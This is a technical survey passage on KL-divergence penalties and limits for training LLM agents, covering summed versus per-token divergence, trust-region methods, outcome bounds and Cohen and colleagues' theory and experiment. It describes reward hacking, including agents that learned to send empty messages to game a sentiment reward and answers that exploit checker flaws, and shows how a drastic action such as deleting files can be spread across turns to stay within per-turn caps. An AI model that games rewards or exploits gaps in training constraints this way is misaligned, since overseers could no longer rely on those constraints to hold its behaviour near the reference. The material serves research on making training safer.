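If the 50-turn agent takes ten more turns and behaves as before, its total divergence rises from 40 to 48 nats while its mean per token stays at 0.002. With a summed penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, the ten extra turns reduce the reward by 0.8, almost as much as a correct answer adds. At $\beta = 0.001$ they reduce it by 0.008. A penalty on the mean per token is the same for 60 turns as for 50.

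A summed penalty differs from a penalty on length because turns in which the policy matches the reference add nothing. But continuing is itself an action, so continuing more often than the reference adds to the penalty. Suppose the reference stops with probability 0.5 after each turn, so its episodes last two turns on average, and the policy differs from it only in how often it stops. If the policy continues 80 per cent of the time, its episodes average five turns, and each decision adds 0.193 nats of divergence, for a total of 0.96. If it continues 90 per cent of the time, its episodes average ten turns and the total is 3.7 nats. No policy can reach those average lengths with a smaller trajectory KL. The mean per turn is 0.37 nats in the second case, and it cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ however long the episodes become.

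*ARES* (2025), a method for training models that reason about images and text, uses this property to justify treating a KL limit as a limit on thinking. If the total divergence is at most $B$, then for any $\lambda > 0$ the expected length $\ell$ of the policy's output satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(B + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda \ell}\big]\Big).$$

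The bound is useful only if the reference model rarely produces very long outputs. It also depends on the total divergence, so a loss that averages divergence over tokens does not give the same guarantee.

Averaging divergence over tokens can favour longer outputs. A response of 500 tokens with a total divergence of 5 nats has a mean of 0.01 nats per token. If the agent adds 500 tokens of routine commentary to which it and the reference assign the same probabilities, the mean falls to 0.005. This creates an incentive to add filler only if the mean is part of the reward, because a penalty added to the loss does not account for how each token affects the rest of the episode.

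A developer who wants shorter episodes can reward them directly. *PI-Mem* adds a bonus of $\lambda_{\text{turn}}(K-k)/(K-1)$ to the reward for correct answers, where $k$ is the number of turns in the episode and $K$ is the maximum. Each additional turn therefore reduces that reward by $\lambda_{\text{turn}}/(K-1)$, regardless of $\beta$.

### Penalties and constraints

A penalty gives each nat a fixed price, while a constraint fixes the number of nats. The constrained problem is

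$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le B.$$

For a single response, *ARES* uses the standard duality result that the best policy under the divergence limit is also the best policy under a penalty with some $\beta$. If the limit doesn't bind, that $\beta$ is zero. The result extends to agents whose policies can depend on the full history.

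A KL limit and a KL penalty behave differently when the reward changes. Suppose a model chooses between a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, and the reference model picks each half the time. With a limit of 0.193 nats, the best the model can do is to be right 80 per cent of the time, and a penalty with $\beta = 0.72$ leads to the same rate. If the developer doubles the reward, the model with the limit stays at 80 per cent, but the model with the penalty rises to 94 per cent.

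With a limit on total divergence, one $\beta$ applies to the whole episode, so the best policy diverges most where each nat of divergence gains the most reward. A cap on each turn needs a separate $\beta$ for every history, and the agent can't exceed the cap in an important turn by diverging less in routine ones.

Developers can approximate a divergence constraint with an adaptive $\beta$. After each batch, a controller compares the measured divergence with a target, raises $\beta$ if the divergence is too high and lowers it if the divergence is well below the target. The target has to specify whether it applies per token, per turn or per trajectory. If episodes become twice as long while the agent's behaviour per token stays the same, a controller that tracks the total divergence per trajectory will raise $\beta$, but one that tracks the mean per token will not.

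Such a controller also works on batch averages and responds after the divergence has occurred. If 99 episodes have an estimated divergence of 5 nats and one has 500, the average is 9.95, which satisfies a target of 10.

### One large deviation or many small ones

Suppose that the agent could take a drastic action in any turn, such as deleting a user's files, and that the reference policy does so with probability one in a million per turn. A policy that always takes this action in one particular turn has a divergence of $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats there. A limit of 20 nats per trajectory permits this and leaves about 6 nats for everything else. A KL penalty can also permit it. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is about 0.014, so the policy gains if the action raises the expected reward by more than that.

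A cap of 1 nat per turn does rule it out. The highest probability $p$ that the policy can give the action satisfies

$$p \ln \frac{p}{10^{-6}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}} = 1,$$

which gives $p \approx 9.5$ per cent. Over 50 turns, however, the policy gets 50 chances. If it gives the action this probability every time until it happens and then behaves like the reference, the action occurs with probability $1 - 0.905^{50} \approx 0.99$. The policy faces the choice 10.4 times on average at 1 nat each, for an expected total of 10.4 nats.

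That is less than the 13.8 nats for taking the action in one chosen turn, because the reference also has 50 chances to take it. Its probability of taking the action at some point in the episode is about 1 in 20,000, and $\ln 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$.

| Limit | Always take the action in one chosen turn | Take it with probability 9.5% each turn until it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 0.002 nats per token, over 20,000 tokens | Allowed | Allowed |
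| 20 nats per trajectory | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 nat per turn | Ruled out | Allowed |
| 1 nat per turn and 5 nats per trajectory | Ruled out | Ruled out |

A cap on each turn therefore limits how much the agent's behaviour can change at a single decision, but not how those changes accumulate. A cap on the trajectory limits the total change, wherever it occurs. A cap on the mean per token limits neither by itself, because the total allowance grows with the length of the episode and the policy can use it all at a single decision. Even in the strictest row, a policy that gives the action a 9.5 per cent chance in each of only the first six turns stays within both caps and takes the action in 45 per cent of episodes.

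How much a per-token cap limits a change in an action's probability also depends on how the model writes the action. Suppose an action has a reference probability of one in a million. Under a cap of 0.7 nats per token, the policy can take it about 7 per cent of the time if a single token accounts for all of its improbability. If the action is instead a string of 20 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, the policy can take it every time.

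Some evidence suggests that training mostly produces small deviations. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) scores a trained agent's actions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, under the base model it started from, and finds that individual actions remain plausible. It measures the shift across the whole trajectory separately, as the sum of log-ratios over all turns. However, its evidence about single actions comes from per-token likelihoods, and averaging these can hide a token that the base model would rarely produce. One token with a log-ratio of 13.8 nats raises the per-token average of a 400-token turn by only 0.035 nats.

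### Trust Region Masking

Most recent work on divergence limits for long outputs concerns the updated policy's divergence from the old policy that generated the training data, not from the reference policy.

The gap exists even before the first update. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can select different subnetworks and change a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9. The ratio for that token is then 900. (Their own example has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would give a ratio of 1/900.)

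The training algorithm predicts the effect of an update from episodes that the old policy generated. The prediction becomes less accurate as the new policy reaches different contexts. Each of the $t-1$ tokens before token $t$ may have shifted the context, so the possible shift grows with $t$, and summing it over $T$ tokens gives an error bound proportional to $T^2$. Li, Liu and colleagues tighten this to $T^{1.5}$ by using the fact that KL divergences add up along a sequence, while the largest difference they allow in the probability of any event grows only with the square root of their sum. If the divergence of the whole sequence, $D$, is small, a third bound grows in proportion to $T$.

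The table gives these bounds for a maximum token divergence of $\delta = 0.0001$ nats and $D = 0.01$. The first column of figures comes from the paper, and the second applies the same formulas to the 20,000-token agent.

| Bound on the prediction error | 4,096 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 | about 40,000 |
| $\tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{1.5}\,\delta$ | 35.0 | 377 |
| $2T\sqrt{\delta D}$ | 8.2 | 40 |

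This is a large improvement, and a further assumption about the largest differences in probability lowers the bound for 4,096 tokens to 4.1. Li, Liu and colleagues describe the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee for long outputs. But the reward lies between 0 and 1, so the true gain can't exceed 1, and a bound of 4.1 guarantees an improvement only if the algorithm's predicted gain exceeds 4.1. The $T^{1.5}$ bound would fall below 1 at 4,096 tokens only if $\delta$ were under 0.000003.

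All the bounds involve the largest divergence at any token, which can be large even when the total is small. For example, a context with a divergence of 1 nat that occurs once in a million episodes adds only a millionth of a nat to the total. Leaving a high-divergence token out of the loss doesn't help, because the two policies still differ there. Trust Region Masking instead drops the whole sequence from the update if any token's divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$, exceeds $\delta$.

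The method doesn't create the guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the limit holds in every context the policy can reach, and in that case there would be no sequences to drop. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend checking the assumption by tracking the share of accepted sequences and keeping that share above 70 per cent. They also prove a result that doesn't need the assumption, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain. At 70 per cent acceptance, the predicted gain would have to exceed 0.3 to guarantee any improvement, even without the other error terms.

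The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. PPO clipping made training less stable, while masking kept it stable with either a maximum of 0.05 nats at any token or an average of 0.001. At looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002, neither limit was enough alone, but the two together were. This supports limiting both single deviations and their accumulation. The theory can't explain the stability, though, because with $\delta = 0.05$ the $T^{1.5}$ family of bounds gives about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens.

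Dropping whole sequences is also harder to justify for agents. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, 66 per cent of 4,096-token sequences survive, compared with 14 per cent of 20,000-token ones. The model would then learn mostly from short episodes. Li, Liu and colleagues propose variants that average the deviation over the sequence. This largely removes the bias against long outputs but no longer rules out a single large deviation. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract more modestly describes the method as reducing the vacuity of earlier bounds.

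The effect of a token-level limit also depends on what it measures. PPO's clipping is based on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, while Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use an estimate of the divergence. A token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, far outside the usual clipping range, although almost no probability has moved. One that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and stays inside the range, although its probability has dropped by 0.19.

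### Ratios for whole turns

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with ordinary PPO. The share of valid tool calls collapsed between steps 250 and 300, and the gradients then became extremely large. Before the collapse, the ratios of the new policy's token probabilities to the old policy's had become erratic on tokens that only mark the output format.

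They replace the separate ratio at each token with one ratio for the whole turn:

$$w_h = \left(\frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)}\right)^{1/L_h}.$$

The exponent makes this the geometric mean of the token ratios. It smooths out erratic tokens, but it measures the average change per token even though it is applied to a whole turn. Suppose the new policy gives each token of a 400-token turn 1.001 times its old probability. The probability of the whole turn rises by a factor of 1.49, but $w_h$ is only 1.001. With a clipping limit of 1.2, the turn's total log-ratio could reach 73 nats before clipping takes effect.

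*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* instead uses the full product of the token ratios, which is 1.49 in the same example, so a limit of 1.2 would take effect. The paper justifies this choice with an error bound based on the number of turns. For 50 turns of 400 tokens and a token cap of 0.0001 nats, the bound is 98 with one ratio for each whole turn. Using separate token ratios adds 798, because they ignore changes in what the policy wrote earlier in the turn. Both figures are too large to guarantee an improvement when the reward is between 0 and 1, but the comparison favours whole-turn ratios.

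The paper also tested the two kinds of ratio with the rest of the method unchanged. The benchmarks were BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA (general-assistant questions) and HLE (expert-level questions):

| Model and ratio | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, token ratios | 45.7% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, whole-turn ratios | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, token ratios | 48.3% | 41.2% | 9.5% |
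| Qwen3-30B-A3B, whole-turn ratios | 50.3% | 43.4% | 10.0% |

Whole-turn ratios also did better on the paper's two other agent benchmarks. This consistency is encouraging, but the researchers chose the best checkpoint from each training run and reported several scores from the same run.

The evidence from Li, Elmahdy and colleagues for the turn ratio alone is weaker. In a single run, the turn ratio greatly reduced the gradients, but performance still dropped sharply at times, so they added a second component. It shrinks an update when clipped tokens would have contributed a large gradient. With both components, training on two question-answering datasets stayed stable in three trials. On medical questions, the PPO version averaged 53.9 per cent and a GRPO version averaged 55.3 per cent. The GRPO version uses only the second component, so the turn ratio can't account for its result.

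The size of the limit may matter as much as how the developer defines it. *LoGRA* (2026) controls the predicted KL divergence of each update in mathematics training. With a budget of 0.00015, accuracy late in training was 71.0 per cent, against 70.3 with fixed-size updates and no KL control. A budget ten times larger lowered it to 63.4. Each setting had only two runs, so the gain from the small budget is uncertain, but the loss from the large one is less likely to be due to chance.

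### Whether the limit should be uniform

An agent's uncertainty about its next token varies over a trajectory. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured this uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, above its level during the initial reasoning. The rise was larger after search results than after Python output. They attribute the rise to the difference between outside text and the model's own reasoning, and its larger size after searches to the greater variety of search results. Their method, ARPO, samples additional continuations where entropy rises after a tool call.

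A uniform limit per token suits this pattern poorly. An agent that always chooses a continuation to which the reference gives a probability of 0.99 diverges by 0.01 nats. If the reference divides its probability equally among 20 continuations, an agent that always chooses one of them diverges by 3 nats. Training an agent to respond in a particular way to a search result may therefore require a large divergence over a few tokens, followed by hundreds of tokens with almost none. The earlier agent's 0.8 nats per turn could all fall in the first 30 tokens after an observation, an average of 0.027 nats per token. A cap of 1 nat per turn would allow this, but a cap of 0.002 nats on every token would prevent it.

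High entropy is a weak reason to relax the limit, however, because the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, not how uncertain it is. Some of the uncertainty may be about wording that doesn't affect what the agent does next. The tokens after an observation also influence the rest of the trajectory, including which tools the agent calls, so a developer could reasonably want a tighter limit there.

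Several methods already treat these tokens or turns differently. *ARES* allows $\beta$ to vary by token and suggests relaxing it in selected stretches of high entropy. *A²TGPO* (2026) adapts PPO's clipping range for each turn. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the advantages of high-entropy tokens after tool calls. It also describes a follow-up to ARPO that discourages branching at consecutive high-entropy steps. Of these, only *ARES* changes the penalty for diverging from a reference policy, and it does so for multimodal reasoning.

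A brief search found no experiment that compares per-turn and whole-trajectory limits on divergence from a fixed reference by training the same agent under each. The closest work is *TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies distillation, in which a student model learns to match a stronger teacher. The main training loss is the KL divergence from the teacher, and *TurnOPD* examines how to average it.

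Zhou and colleagues found that early turns dominated the loss when every token had equal weight. On ALFWorld, the first turn accounted for about a quarter of the loss, and the last third of the turns they could measure reliably accounted for less than 5 per cent. Early turns had larger divergences, and many episodes ended before the later turns. Gradually shifting from equal weight per token to equal weight per turn raised the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 83.0 to 85.1 per cent. The gain is modest, since the baseline's score varied by 1.7 points between evaluations late in training. It also came from learning more from a teacher in later turns, whereas a reference penalty restrains learning there.

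Zhou and colleagues found that in the later turns of ALFWorld, failed episodes often had a lower divergence from the teacher than successful ones. They suggest that a failing agent repeats itself, which makes the next token easy for both models to predict. They prove that if the context fixes the same share $\lambda$ of both models' next-token probability, the measured divergence is at most $1-\lambda$ times the divergence between the remaining parts. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it is at most a tenth of that divergence. The proof applies to any two models, so an agent stuck in a loop could satisfy a strict limit per token or per turn while making choices that the reference model would rarely have made.

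## What a small divergence guarantees about outcomes

Developers care about divergence partly because they want to know whether training could make the agent do something disastrous, such as delete a user's files. A limit on the trajectory KL limits the probability of such an outcome only if the outcome is very unlikely under the reference policy.

### A bound on the probability of any outcome

Let $K$ be the trajectory KL. Suppose that an outcome has probability $p$ under the policy and probability $q$ under the reference, with both acting in the same environment. Reducing each trajectory to a yes or no (did the outcome happen?) discards information, which cannot increase the divergence. Therefore

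$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; K.$$

The left-hand side equals $p\ln(1/q)$, plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is at most $\ln 2$. So

$$p \;\le\; \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

If $q$ is one in a billion, $\ln(1/q)$ is 20.7, and the outcome has a probability of at most 8 per cent at $K = 1$ and 52 per cent at $K = 10$. Solving the first inequality numerically gives somewhat tighter limits:

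| Trajectory KL (nats) | Simple bound, $q$ = one in a billion | Exact limit, $q$ = one in a billion | Exact limit, $q$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 76% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | No limit |

The environment kernel cancels from $K$, so we can apply the bound without a model of the environment. The bound also covers harm that doesn't appear in the trajectory, such as damage an email causes a week after the agent sends it, provided that the chance of harm given the trajectory doesn't depend on which model produced the trajectory.

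These limits are weak for a system that runs many episodes. Even a trajectory KL of 0.0001 nats allows a one-in-a-billion outcome to become about 12,000 times as likely. The limit disappears once $K$ reaches $\ln(1/q)$. The 50-turn agent described earlier has a total of 40 nats, so there is no limit on any outcome with a reference probability above about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The real risk may be lower than the bound, since some outcomes depend on chance events that the agent can't influence.

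The bound also does little to preserve the reference's good habits. Suppose the reference asks for confirmation before 90 per cent of deletions. A policy that never asks diverges by only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats at each such decision, because the reference already deletes without asking 10 per cent of the time.

A penalty with a fixed $\beta$ guarantees less than a limit on $K$ does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective can have a $K$ of up to $1/\beta$, or 1,000 nats at $\beta = 0.001$. In a deterministic environment, the exact optimum multiplies no trajectory's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$, which gives the sharper bound $p \le q\,e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an outcome with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference stays below 1 in 45,000. The bound is useless at $\beta = 0.001$, and it applies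 only to the exact optimum, which training rarely reaches.

Each of these bounds requires a value for $q$. If a developer runs the reference for 10,000 episodes and sees no deletions, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on $q$ is about 3 in 10,000. At that value of $q$, the simple bound is 21 per cent at $K = 1$ and uninformative at $K = 10$. The episodes also have to come from the environment where the agent will work, since both $q$ and $K$ can differ between environments.

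### A safe demonstrator and an unsafe imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that $q$ may not be tiny, even if the reference is an ideal imitator of people who would never do the harmful thing.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{demonstrator})$ can still be infinite. For example, suppose the demonstrator never deletes files and the imitator does so 0.1 per cent of the time. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has no divergence from it, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because it sometimes deletes files.

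Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's lifetime as one long episode and measure the divergence under the worst sequence of observations:

$$\max_{o}\; \sum_{a}\, \Big(\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big) \log \frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\prod_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

For the earlier search agent, this worst case is 0.688 nats, which occurs when every search misses. The trajectory KL is 0.474 nats when 30 per cent of searches miss. For other agents and environments, the trajectory KL can exceed the worst case, because an environment can respond to the agent's actions, unlike a fixed sequence of observations. This doesn't affect their main theorem, whose proof bounds the log-ratio for every sequence of actions and observations.

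That theorem is about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable predictor. It gives a predictor whose program is $n$ bits long an initial weight of $2^{-n}$, then adjusts the weights according to how well each one predicted the data. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take an event that has never happened in the imitator's history and that a short program can describe.
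2. For every predictor, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards expects the demonstrator to pursue near-maximal reward. Its program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, which describe the event, the reward, the target level of reward and a search for a policy that achieves it.
3. The two predictors agreed on all the past data, so the data cannot change their relative weights. The second keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
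4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives each sequence of reward-seeking actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. That policy's divergence from the imitator is at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats. (The paper prints $\Delta/\log 2$, which is a looser limit.)

If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 13.9 nats, however long the agent then kept pursuing reward. The agent could also copy the reference until the event and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

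This doesn't contradict the outcome bound, because the bound depends on the imitator's probability of the harmful outcome. That probability can be around $2^{-20}$, or one in a million, while the demonstrator's is zero. More training data doesn't help much. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

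How much the theorem matters in practice depends on further premises. Near-maximal reward has to be harmful, which Cohen and colleagues support with earlier work on misspecified rewards. The training algorithm has to find the reward-seeking policy, whereas the theorem proves only that the policy exists. Most importantly, $\Delta$ has to be small. Cohen and colleagues describe its constant part as small but don't calculate a total for any real task. If $\Delta$ were 300 bits, the limit would be 208 nats, and the theorem would not show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe. Language models are also not Solomonoff inductors, although both have to give some probability to behaviour they can't rule out.

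Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.1 on that distance would let a policy take a catastrophic action 10 per cent of the time even if the reference never took it. If the KL divergence is finite, the policy can't take any action that the reference never takes.

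### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a language model would exploit its reference in this way. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. After each reply, a separate sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, counting both the teacher's and the student's.

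A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. A low penalty stopped constraining the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a high penalty prevented it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built a limit into the policy. At each token, the network output the fraction of the episode's remaining KL budget to use. The budget rose gradually during the first half of training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats.

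The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher usually led to an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, because once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model was also likely to produce more of them. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the agent kept the conversation silent less reliably.

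GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The lower divergence per token therefore didn't make the behaviour more normal, and they advise developers to consider the total divergence.

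The results fit the outcome bound. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour almost certain only if the reference assigns it a probability of at least about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. With 20 nats, the threshold is about 2 in a billion. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just apologised for bothering them. This is their judgement, not a measurement, but if they are right, the base model overestimates how often people do this.

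The experiment was small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned to get much reward. It also tested only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour that the agent could adopt with little divergence, and the experiment involved no unprecedented event or complex plan. But it does show that a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats can be enough to replace ordinary conversation with something much worse.

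### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious reference |
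|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the files | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leave them alone | 0.30 | 0.399 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Delete them | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.20 |

If the set contains the true demonstrator, the cautious reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. In this example, any policy that sometimes deletes the files has infinite divergence from the reference.

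An earlier result by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda implies that requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. The imitator is hard to build, however. The exact version is intractable, and although a small ensemble of models might approximate it, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approximation where a catastrophe is possible. The ensemble might not include a model that rules out the harmful action. The method would also limit the performance of any agent whose best strategies are ones no person would use.

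### Improbable actions and harmful states

Even with a trustworthy reference, the penalty depends on how improbable an action is under the reference, not on how much harm it does. Suppose that in some situation the reference runs a destructive command 2 per cent of the time and uses a harmless phrase one time in a million. Always running the command adds 3.9 nats to the divergence, less than the 13.8 nats added by always using the phrase.

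Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches. They use the *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. In one of their simulations, a policy controls a diabetic patient's insulin, and the measured reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

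Their theory starts from a measured reward $\tilde R$ that has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the reference visits. They say that *reward hacking* occurs when optimising $\tilde R$ makes the true reward lower than the reference's. Writing $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ for the changes in average reward relative to the reference, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

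$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right), \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1\Big].$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and training raises the measured reward by one standard deviation. If the $\chi^2$ divergence is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

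Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better:

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
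| Glucose control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat responses | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Penalising occupancy made the largest difference in the glucose simulation, where the KL penalty on actions prevented a disaster but didn't improve on the reference. The chat task has only one step, so penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, and the small gain comes from using $\chi^2$ instead of KL.

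The method didn't always help. In traffic control, a $\chi^2$ penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than the ordinary KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. Their algorithm has to run the reference policy in the environment and train another network to distinguish the reference policy's states from those of the policy being trained, which an ordinary KL penalty doesn't require.

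### Sums, averages and the choice of divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the divergence between action distributions can't in general guarantee an improvement in true reward. This is consistent with the outcome bound, because their theorem is about the average divergence per step, while the bound uses the sum over steps.

Their proof uses a good state and a bad state, with no way back from the bad one. At each step, the reference leaves the good state with probability $1-\gamma$, and the policy leaves it twice as often. For an episode that begins in the good state:

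| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Time in the bad state, reference → policy | Average divergence (nats) | Summed divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% → 66% | 0.0013 | 0.131 |
| 0.999 | 50% → 67% | 0.00013 | 0.129 |

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average divergence goes to zero but the harm stays the same, so a penalty on the average eventually has no effect. The summed divergence hardly changes, and a limit on it restricts how much worse outcomes can get but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

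Laidlaw and colleagues also expect penalties on actions and on occupancy to differ once language models use tools. They prove that for KL divergence the two penalties are equal when the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. But if the state is the agent's full history, they are also equal in a random environment, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

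The two penalties do differ if "state" means the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of a disk. Many histories can produce the same contents, so the KL divergence between the distributions of disk contents is at most the summed divergence of the actions, and a limit on the sum is stricter than the same limit on disk contents. The advantage of penalising world states is that the agent can change its wording or learn a new tool syntax without penalty when the result is the same.

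The choice between KL and $\chi^2$ matters most for rare outcomes. Applied to whole trajectories, a $\chi^2$ divergence gives the bound

$$p \;\le\; q + \sqrt{\chi^2\, q(1-q)}.$$

If the $\chi^2$ divergence is 1, the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome can rise to about 3 in 100,000. That implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats, but a KL limit of 0.69 nats alone would allow the same outcome to reach 4.2 per cent. The $\chi^2$ limit is tighter because it averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. The $\chi^2$ limit is also harder to satisfy over a long episode. If $\chi^2$ is 0.2 at every turn, whatever the history, the total over 50 turns is $1.2^{50} - 1$, or about 9,100, and estimating that total depends on rare trajectories with very large ratios.

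### Whether KL penalties reduce reward hacking

When the agent gives a single response, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference's odds between any two answers with equal reward, even if one is good and the other bad. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as the baseline for a study of imperfect answer checkers. If a fifth of the reference's accepted answers exploit a flaw in the checker, a fifth of the optimal policy's accepted answers will too, at any $\beta$.

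Take a reference that writes a correct answer 20 per cent of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5 per cent of the time:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 38% | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 80% | 20% | Almost none |

A stronger penalty does reduce hacking, but it reduces correct answers in the same proportion.

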